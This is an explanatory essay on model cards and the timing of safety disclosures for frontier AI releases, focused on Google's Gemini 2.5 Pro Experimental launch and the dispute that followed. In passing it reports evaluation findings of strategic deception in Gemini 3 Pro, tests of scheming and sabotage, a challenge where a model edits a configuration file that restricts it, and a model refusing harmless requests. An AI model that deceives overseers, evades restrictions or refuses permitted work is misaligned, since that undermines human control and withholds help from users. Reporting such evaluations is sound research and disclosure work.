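# Model cards and the disclosure of safety information when frontier AI models are released

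## What a model card is and how AI models are released

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes what the model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Researchers proposed the format in 2018 for small programs that each did one job, and the cards were then a page or two long. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others now publish cards for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These cards can be more than a hundred pages long, partly because they cover dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give someone serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

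Three sets of voluntary commitments cover this kind of disclosure: those companies made to the White House in July 2023, the G7's code of conduct from later that year, and those companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some powerful models have still reached the public weeks before their model cards, or without one. Whether that breaks a promise depends partly on which document the critic has in mind and what counts as releasing a model, both of which are less clear than they seem.

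### The 2018 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They objected that a company could release a trained model with no standard account of how well it worked, or for whom, so errors came to light only once the model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later showed with other researchers that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Older industries had dealt with similar problems. Electronics makers publish datasheets for their components, and since 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender.

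The proposed card has nine sections. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version and type of model. "Intended use" lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind and the uses the developer advises against. "Factors" lists whatever might change the model's performance, including the people it is applied to, the camera or microphone, and the surroundings (face detectors do worse in poor light). The other sections are metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not ask for trade secrets, and it accepts a basic description of training data that is proprietary.

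The quantitative analyses matter most because the developer reports results for each group instead of one average. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of a program that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The example card reports four error rates on a public set of celebrity photographs, broken down by gender, by age group, and by the two combined. When the program labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. It also missed many real smiles among men as a whole. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. A software company can use the breakdown to see that the program might be suitable for picking out fun moments in a photo album but might be a poor choice for a varied audience.

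A second example compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the groups these words describe much more evenly. A card for one version would therefore mislead a user of the other, so Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each new release. They pictured the card accompanying a model on release, after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks.

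The developer writes the model card, so its accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. No later version of the format has removed this weakness. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that any standard is unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term, and recommends outside audits alongside them.

### From one program to general-purpose models

The model card format first ran into difficulty with models that were built into products. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful content in one product and choose posts to recommend in another. A reader would learn little about either product from a card on the classifier alone. Meta responded with the "system card", which covers the whole system of models and other software. Its pilot described how Instagram ranks posts in a user's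 feed.

General-purpose language models caused a deeper change in model cards. A model that can write code, discuss chemistry and draft letters lacks the single intended use and short list of possible errors that a smile detector has. OpenAI (2023) attached a long system card to its technical report on GPT-4. The card described the risks OpenAI foresaw, including disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation, and what it had done to reduce them. That work included adversarial testing, in which subject experts try to draw harmful output from the model. The card still covered bias, but it also covered the harm a person could do with the model's help.

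Model cards then became tied to the decision to release. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) included a scorecard that rated the model's risk on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards.

Describing the testing behind such grades can take many pages. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, counted more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk on pages 88 to 103 of Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus. One measured whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, and another tested whether it could get around DNA synthesis companies' screening of orders.

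The terms "model card" and "system card" have since become largely interchangeable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, refers to itself as "this model card" in its introduction. In its broad sense, "model card" covers both kinds of document.

### Four documents, one model

A frontier developer may publish several documents about its models' safety, and people often conflate them when arguing about missing model cards. The release of Gemini 3 Pro by Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) in November 2025 shows how these documents relate to each other.

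The safety framework comes first. It is the company's standing, general policy for its models, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force for Gemini 3 Pro, dates from two months before the model's launch. The policy is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level.

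Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. It covers the model's inputs and outputs, training data, hardware, distribution, benchmark results, intended uses, known limitations and content safety, and it ends with one table of results under the framework. The cybersecurity row is only a few lines long. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set and none of 13 from a newer one. These results put it past the alert threshold but below the critical level.

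A reader has to open a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), to find out what those numbers mean. The 12 older challenges test single tasks at a professional level, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. Google gave weight to the model's failure to solve any of the 13 newer challenges because they simulate complete attacks with several stages.

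Some findings appear in the report but not in the card. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was poor at acting covertly and at working out its own situation. The card includes its scores on those two skills but not the finding on deception.

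The technical report is the fourth type. It resembles an academic paper, usually describes a whole family of models, and mostly covers their performance. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is an example. Developers may plan to publish the report after they first release a model. Google DeepMind promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one technical report per model family, once the series was generally available. The Gemini 3 Pro card refers readers to a web page about methods for more on the benchmarks.

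Google only recently began dividing the information between documents this way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published three months before Gemini 3 Pro was released, still included the detailed framework results. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally put theirs in one long system card. A complaint that a company "published no safety report" can therefore be true of one document but not another.

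### Who reads model cards

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers, companies deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

People still ordinarily use model cards to choose a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that model cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how staff at Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, wrote their own cards to show students each model's costs, limits and privacy implications when they choose one. The staff had not yet tested whether the cards improved students' choices. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), companies that build products on other companies' models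 need more than this, because their risk depends on the whole system around the model.

Readers want different things from a card. In the interviews for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a compliance expert asked for the system's risk level and an explanation of how it was determined, while a developer wanted a star rating.

For frontier models, another group reads cards to hold developers to account. Stanford researchers checked GPT-4's system card item by item for a transparency scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, and gave no credit on the copyright status of the training data because OpenAI had not disclosed it. Reporters also notice when a card is missing, and Fortune (2025) treated one such case as an apparent breach of Google's promises. Hospitals, schools and public agencies depend on the same documents but have less time to search them, and Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI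 Transparency Atlas*, found usage information under 97 different section names.

A late model card affects some of these readers more than others. A researcher who scores companies once a year loses little if the card comes out a month after the model, but a hospital that adopts the model in its first week has to decide without it.

### The stages of a release

Developers usually release a model in stages and have less control over it as the release proceeds. Each company defines its own stages and can skip some of them for a given model.

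At first, only the developer's staff can use the model, and the developer can retrain, replace or drop it without telling anyone. Internal use has its own risks, since staff may use the model for AI research. Google DeepMind reported that outside testers had concluded Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by sabotaging such research during internal deployment.

Next, the developer may give access to outsiders it chooses, such as business partners, safety testers or a government institute, and it can revoke anyone's access. The model is often still changing at this point. The outside safety testers for Gemini 3 Pro worked on an earlier version, and Google relied on its own checks to conclude that the final version was not materially more capable.

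An experimental or beta release opens the model to many more people but labels it as unfinished. Google's *Experimental models*, an older help page for developers, described such models as available to all users but not for production use, meaning use in products that customers rely on. Google could swap one for another without notice and did not guarantee that any would become stable. Some experimental models never become stable. According to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and the index lists no card for it.

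A preview is nominally the stage after an experimental release. Under the definitions that Google adopted by September 2025, developers may use a preview model in production, usually pay for it, and get at least two weeks' notice before Google withdraws it. Other companies' previews may be open only to selected partners. The distinction between experimental and preview models has not always been clear. The older help page placed experimental models within "Preview", and in May 2025 Google DeepMind revised one of its model cards to change a model's name from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental".

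In practice, a preview can be a full commercial launch. Google announced Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" and offered it across a suite of its products the same day (Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). It then ranked first among the 147 models tracked in Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Less than four months later, Google withdrew it in favor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, another preview. One user complained in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) that Google had given eleven days' notice instead of the promised two weeks. Google lists no stable version of Gemini 3 Pro, so a rule that required model cards only for stable models would not have covered this top-ranked model.

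General availability is the stage at which the developer offers a model as a stable, supported product. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* defines a stable model as one that Google supports for production use from its release date, typically with a retirement date after which nobody can use it. Stable models usually don't change, so businesses can build on them. The developer still runs the model on its own servers and can add safeguards, block an abusive customer or retire the model.

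Publishing the weights ends that control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. The developer can correct the card and release a better version, but it cannot recall the copies. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and publishes those of a smaller family, Gemma. It also runs Gemma models for customers on its own servers, and Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists the launch stage of one of them as "Experimental". That label applies to the hosted service, not to the weights, which anyone can download and keep.

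## How Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a model card

The best-known dispute over a missing model card began in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model. Google published a first card 22 days later, and the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations 12 days after that. In August, the company disclosed that the British government's testers had received the model only after its public release.

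### The release and Google's first explanations

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on March 25, 2025. In its launch post, Google wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It had entered in first place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. It also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the best result for a model working without tools. The post contained nothing about safety tests. Developers could use the model that day in Google AI Studio, the company's site for trying and building on its models, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Google promised to announce prices within weeks for customers who wanted to use it in production at scale.

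By March 28, Google was also offering the model to users of Workspace, its office software, according to the company's *Weekly Recap* (2025). A day later, it lifted the paywall and opened the model to everyone with the Gemini app. Android Authority (2025) reproduced the announcement on X, where Google said it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

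When Fortune asked about the missing card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before releasing it, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations, which Google runs during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run to inform the decision to release. The spokesperson did not mention dangerous-capability evaluations, but did not present the list as complete. The spokesperson also said that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming".

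The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental, as TIME later recounted. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. Google used experimental releases, she said, to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. Her explanation was consistent with Google's treatment of Gemini 2.0 Pro, another experimental release, which has no card in the company's index. But the release of 2.5 Pro does not seem to have been limited, since Google had opened it to all its free users five days before she spoke.

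Neither answer dealt with outside testing, although Fortune had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. When Nolan and Kahn published their article on April 9, Google had still not released a card.

### The card of April 16

Google DeepMind published the first card on April 16. TIME reported that it was eight pages long, including the cover, while Fortune counted six. The card was titled "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" because Google was by then offering the model as a preview. But the benchmark scores came from the experimental model of March 25, and Google DeepMind went back to the name "Experimental" when it revised the card in May. The card therefore covered the model people had been using for three weeks. Doshi had described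 a period of feedback and improvement before a card appeared, but Google published the card for the same model under a new label, two months before general availability.

Much of the card is about performance, including a full-page table that compares Gemini with five rival models on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The safety section takes up about two pages at the end. In it, Google DeepMind wrote that evaluations and red teaming (adversarial testing) had taken place "prior to release". It listed the types of evaluation and said that an internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, had reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions.

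The only safety figures were five scores from automated tests. Each is a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model two generations older, so a reader can learn that violations of Google's content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points but not how often the new model still broke them. The scores were also fragile. When Google revised the card on May 9, three of the five changed considerably for the same model:

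| Automated test | Card of April 16 | Card of May 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Content violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Content violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Content violations, questions about images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

(The figures are percentage points relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. A fall in violations is an improvement, as is a rise in the last two rows.)

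Google DeepMind explained that it had since improved the tests and that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. This is reasonable, but it means most of the gains the first card reported in following instructions and handling images disappeared under the improved tests.

The first card listed two main safety limitations, which were that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy". The card had almost no information on dangerous capabilities. One item in the list of evaluation types confirmed that Google had carried out evaluations under its safety framework, but the card did not include the results or state whether the model had reached a critical capability level or the alert threshold below it. Google said a separate report on the subject was "coming soon". The card did not mention external testers.

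Google called the charge that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), published the day after the card came out. The company repeated its plan to publish a fuller report only once per model family. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or had a new policy of holding back the results until the full release. He also worried that a single report per model family might miss what matters about a particular model, because companies adapt a base model for coding or cybersecurity and the adapted version can behave very differently.

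### The dangerous-capability results

On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a much longer version that contained the dangerous-capability results. TIME described it as 17 pages. Google revised the card again on May 9 to add a newer version of the model, and the details below come from that revision.

The most important result was in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind gave the March model two sets of hacking challenges, ranging in difficulty from college student to experienced professional level. The first set required breaking into a simulated server and retrieving hidden information. The model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. The second set tested skills that real attackers need, such as scouting a target and staying hidden after breaking in, and the model solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges.

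With these results, the model passed an alert threshold. Above that threshold is a critical level, at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level but that a revised model might within months. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The warning is the most important omission from the first card. Google judged that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm, and the published scores do not contradict that judgment. But the company considered the warning serious enough to change its plans, and outsiders could not read about it in the card until the model had been free to use for a month.

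The model stayed below the alert thresholds in the other areas. Its answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics were more detailed than those of its predecessors, and some were potentially actionable, but it could not reliably help a user past the main obstacles to building a weapon. Google also tested whether the model could deceive its overseers. The model passed 2 of 5 challenges on acting without arousing suspicion and 2 of 11 on understanding its own situation. One of those 11 challenges requires a model to notice that a configuration file is restricting it and change the file.

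The longer card also contained the first mention of outside testers, in the part on weapons. Google DeepMind did not name them and reported only its own results. Its experts graded the model's written answers to biological, radiological and nuclear questions but left the chemical ones to the outside testers. As a result, the card has multiple-choice scores for chemistry but no expert assessment.

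### The June documents

Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on June 17, unchanged from a preview that Google had labeled June 5. The technical report on the model family is also dated June 17. Fortune later wrote that the longer report seemed to have appeared in late June, months after the full version, which is wrong if it meant this report. By June 17 the model had improved at hacking, solving 6 of the 12 hard challenges in the skills test, up from 4 in March, but Google still placed it below the critical level.

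The technical report included the first real account of the outside testing. Google paid a small number of civil society and commercial organizations to test the model for several weeks using their own methods. The testers worked through AI Studio, could see only the model's outputs, and could turn down the safety filters as far as the site allowed. One group gave the model goals that it could reach only through deception or sabotage, and found it about as capable of scheming as other models. In another test, specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers and used the model to draw up a plan, and the testers graded whether its science and logistics would work. The model's information was often accurate, but its steps were too general to help an attacker.

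Google again did not name the outside groups. It said they had tested a preview labeled May 6 and acknowledged that they had not tested the final version. The report describes no outside testing of the March model, although the longer spring card had already mentioned outside testers.

Google updated the model card again on June 27. This version covers the generally available model, the May preview and the March experimental release, and it remains the latest card for the model in Google DeepMind's index. Google therefore did eventually document the experimental release, which it did not do for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

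### The parliamentarians' letter

On August 29, 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, in an open letter to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of breaking the commitments it had signed at the Seoul summit. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized the letter, and its volunteers emailed their own representatives asking them to sign. The signatories came from more than ten parties, and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as Westminster. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The number on the group's website has since risen to 63.

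PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) complains mainly that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without a safety report and did not tell journalists whether governments took part in the testing. PauseAI's background paper, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that the late report violated the "spirit" of one commitment, while the silence about governments explicitly violated another. The letter's signatories also rejected the experimental label as an excuse, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". One signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release in TIME to a carmaker inviting the public to send in feedback when the brakes fail.

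The signatories were less careful about the model card. They wrote that only a "minimal" card had appeared a month after the release. Google published the short card after 22 days and had replaced it with a longer one by a few days after the one-month mark. The signatories do not mention the longer card, but they fairly criticize the lack of substantive detail about outside evaluations, which is missing from both versions.

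They asked Google for three things:

1. a definition of "deployment" under which a publicly accessible model counts as deployed;
2. a specific timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models;
3. for each release, the names of the government agencies and other outside parties that test the model, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied through the press that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME and Fortune that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google also said it stood by its testing and reporting.

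Google gave TIME more detail. It named three of the outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after the March 25 release. Fortune had been asking about the institute since the spring. Google's spokesperson had publicly described the institute's checks as part of the company's "development process". That could be true of the versions Google released in May and June, but the institute cannot have checked the March model before its release.

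This partly met the third request, but it covered only one model and did not include the dates of any tests. In the replies that TIME and Fortune printed, Google did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports.

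## The case for publishing a model card once the model is finished

Google's answer to its critics in April 2025 was that a full model card could wait until the production launch. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, described this as a difference between Google and its rivals. The company has given its reasons piecemeal, in help pages, statements to reporters and a report to the OECD, the intergovernmental organization that monitors how companies apply the G7's code of conduct. Put together, they make a respectable argument:

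1. A developer releases an experimental model to learn from the people who use it.
2. The developer will change the model before production, partly because of what it learns.
3. A card for every version would soon be out of date.
4. The developer runs safety tests before each release, and these protect users whether or not it publishes the results.
5. The full card therefore belongs to the production launch, when the model stops changing and businesses begin to rely on it.

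Google and OpenAI have both argued that some releases don't need a full report. Google planned one detailed report for each family of models, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### Learning from users

Feedback can be a safety measure, which strengthens the feedback argument. Google (2025) told the OECD that its evaluations mainly cover risks it already knows about. Its red teams also look for unknown ones, but a few specialists will not think of everything that a large number of users will try. Google therefore called a gradual approach to deployment "a critical risk mitigation". It releases a product first to its own staff, then to trusted testers outside the company, and then to "a small portion of our user base", checking at each stage that the safeguards work before it expands. On this view, an experimental release is part of the testing, and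 a card published on the first day would lack whatever users later found.

Experimental models also change quickly. Google's old help page lists two that came out a week apart in November 2024. According to its developer release notes, Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March 25 and June 5, 2025. When the second came out in May, Google automatically moved developers using the paid March version to it.

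A developer can still publish a short, dated card and revise it later, as Google did. Its revised card of May 9 came out three days after the May version of the model and showed the March and May results side by side. Google DeepMind had rerun the benchmarks, the automated safety tests, a child safety assessment and part of the cybersecurity tests. It carried over the March conclusions on weapons, AI research and deception, with about a sentence of explanation for each. The company has since kept up a faster pace, with the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash dated 20 days apart in Google DeepMind's index.

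Frequent changes arguably make dated cards more useful. A developer whose software Google had switched to a new model in May would want to know which published results still applied. Google also kept the March model available for free after the paid version appeared, and did not shut it down until June 26, three months after its release.

A better reason for delay is that early results can be wrong. In the May card, Google DeepMind replaced its March results on deception with results from newer versions of the tests, and corrected its figures on a set of AI research tasks. A company that publishes early has to make such corrections in public, and critics may hold them against it. But these corrections took up only a few lines. Google had also published a page of benchmark scores for the same unfinished model on the day it was released, so it is hard to see why it was too early to publish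 safety figures.

The claim that Google had already tested the model also does little to justify waiting until general availability to publish the model card. If the tests were complete on release day, Google had results to publish, and writing them up would justify a delay of only days or weeks. Google can use private tests to decide whether to release a model, but they don't help a hospital decide whether to use it, because the hospital needs to know where the model fails at the hospital's own tasks.

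### One detailed report per model family

Google's plan would avoid repeating the same material in separate long reports, because models in a family share much of their design and training. A single report also makes comparison easier. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, for example, shows models from three generations side by side. Its dangerous-capability tests cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the family. If that model cannot give serious help with a weapon, a smaller one built in much the same way probably can't either.

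The same reasoning can extend to later versions. If a model stays under one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, that is also evidence about its successors, because Google assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly and that no model built before the next round of tests will go from below the alert threshold to the critical level.

The assumption held up well between the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the results on the cybersecurity skills test, which Google ran on both:

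| Difficulty | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Relying on an earlier model's results was harder to justify between generations. Google DeepMind wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would not reach a critical level. That was correct, but tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that it had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google could no longer assume that the next version would be safe in that respect. Results for a known base model can support a conclusion about a small update, but a developer still has to run tests to learn when those results are no longer reliable.

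Kevin Bankston's objection, which Kahn and Nolan reported, was about fine-tuned versions of a model, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. The extra training might make such a version better than its base model at a dangerous task, or weaken the tendency to refuse that the developer had trained into the original.

The best reply is that Google does check new versions after a round of post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. Under the April 2026 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind compares them with the last fully assessed version. It looks at factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may rerun some of the automated tests for dangerous capabilities. It does a full assessment if the model has gained enough capability to undermine the original case for accepting its risks. Google also still publishes cards for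 specialized models. Its index includes separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer through its screen.

This reply works better for what a model can do than for how it behaves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash reached none of the levels in the framework when Google tested it for dangerous capabilities. Google judged that 3.8 Flash was not materially more capable in those areas, and so was unlikely to reach any of the levels either. But in an automated multilingual test, the new model's rate of content violations was 5.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Google's staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious, so the decline may not matter much. Still, nobody could have learned of it from a report on 3.7 Flash. Bankston's objection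 therefore seems right about refusals and other safety behavior, which a developer can retest with little effort for each version, and weaker about dangerous capabilities.

Another weakness of the policy is that Google decides what counts as a family. In its April 16 card, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the next model in the "Gemini 2.0 series" but promised a technical report on the "2.5 series". The Gemini 3 family began in November 2025 and was still growing ten months later, when 3.8 Flash came out. A report published at the start of that period would have missed most of the models, and waiting until the end would have made it very late for the first ones. Family reports also leave a gap for models that never become generally available, since Google DeepMind described the Gemini 2.5 report as covering the models that had. Separate cards can fill these gaps, but only if Google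 publishes them without waiting for the family report.

### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" reason

Also in April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This reason did not depend on GPT-4.1 being unfinished. OpenAI did publish a safety report on o3 and o4-mini.

The reasoning is that dangerous-capability tests exist to catch the first model that crosses a capability threshold, and a model that trails others already tested is unlikely to be the first. Similarly, as Nolan and Kahn described it, the companies' pledge to the White House to publish reports covers only major releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. Testers are also in short supply, so it makes sense to use them where the risk is greatest.

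OpenAI was right about the benchmarks. Google DeepMind's May card has scores for both GPT-4.1 and o3 on six tests, and GPT-4.1 is behind on all of them. It scored 5.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 20.3% for o3, and 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, against 69.1%.

But OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, an older model with a published system card. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. The results for GPT-4o therefore do not set an upper limit on what GPT-4.1 can do. OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's risks low enough for release, but Kahn and Nolan pointed out that outsiders could not know whether the same was true of a more capable model.

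The results for o3 might be enough to judge GPT-4.1's safety if GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 at dangerous tasks and had safeguards about as good. The first condition is likely, given how far GPT-4.1 trailed on everything else, although a model can trail overall and still be strong in one area. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows for this possibility by letting the company check models that are "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment. Lower capability doesn't imply equally good safeguards, though, and a weaker model that helps with an attack can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

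So a less capable model may need fewer tests, but it still needs some of its own. OpenAI could have published a page or two comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 on a handful of dangerous tasks and on how often each refused harmful requests. Readers could then have checked the company's reasoning instead of taking it on trust.

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for developers and later added it to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* recommends the model for small teams that must work fast "without compromising safety or compliance". A team that took this advice would have wanted safety results for GPT-4.1 itself, and the model card for o3 could not substitute for them.

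### Small trials and open releases

Almost all of the reasons for waiting to publish a model card apply when a developer gives a model to a few dozen testers. The developer knows who they are, can tell them its concerns directly, and can end their access if something goes wrong. The people who would normally read a model card can't use the model yet, and by the time they can, it may have changed. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework makes a similar allowance. It requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but allows an exception for low-risk cases such as "a small number of trusted testers". This rule covers testing rather than publication, but the exception depends on how risky the deployment is, and the framework does not mention an experimental label.

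Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was open to every free user of the Gemini app within four days of its release. Google could learn from these users, perhaps more than from a small group, but it could not brief them all privately. A published card would not have stopped them from sending feedback, and a list of known weaknesses might have improved that feedback. Google notes that experimental models typically have tighter limits on how much each person can use them. These limits reduce the volume of misuse, but they do not stop a malicious user who needs only a few good answers.

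Even then, part of the argument holds. A long technical report can come some months after the release, and a small update can rely on earlier dangerous-capability results if the developer explains why they still apply. But the argument doesn't justify making the public wait for the production release to get any card, partly because a model may never reach production. Gemini 3 Pro never did, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview when Google updated its list of models in mid-2026.

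Google no longer follows the rule it defended in April 2025, at least for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's card is dated the day its preview launched, and Google published its detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous capabilities without waiting for a stable version.

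## The case for publishing a model card whenever the public can use the model

Critics of late model cards argue that a model's risk depends on what it can do and who can use it, and that calling it "experimental" changes neither. They conclude that a developer should publish the card by the day the public gets access, whatever the developer calls the release stage.

The critics include PauseAI UK, Kevin Bankston, Oxford Internet Institute professor Sandra Wachter and the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Within days, Transformer called the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". The critics make four arguments, which differ in strength and support publishing different information.

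### Exposure

A person who wants to misuse a model needs only access to it. Once Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users, an attacker could use it as easily as anyone else. PauseAI UK therefore considers a model deployed once anyone online can use it.

On its own, this is an argument for testing and safeguards but not for publication, since a model card doesn't stop an attacker. *Google breaks its promises*, in the newsletter Transformer, argues that because companies were regulating themselves, publication was the only way to hold them to good practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons, and Google was advertising a model that beat theirs. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had checked for the same danger.

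Google's later results showed that the worry about bioweapons was mostly unfounded, but people who defend computer networks had waited a month for the warning about cyberattacks.

An unfinished model can reach a great many people. In August 2026, an unnamed developer put a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. According to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026), use peaked at more than 5 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in one day. Six days after the launch, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash.

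### Consent

Steven Croft's comparison with a carmaker is about the people who try the model. He told TIME that companies should "not involve the public in experimentation" at all. That goes too far, because plenty of people like trying unfinished software. It is more convincing to say that people can agree to be test subjects but should first get the facts the developer already has. By calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", Google warned users that it might fail but didn't tell them where. One reader commented under the Transformer article that they had used the model a lot that week and now had to work out whether they could ethically continue.

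Ox Alpha's users knew even less. They could learn from the listing that the provider kept their prompts, but not who the provider was. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* pointed out that European data protection law requires a contract with a named processor, which is impossible when the provider is anonymous.

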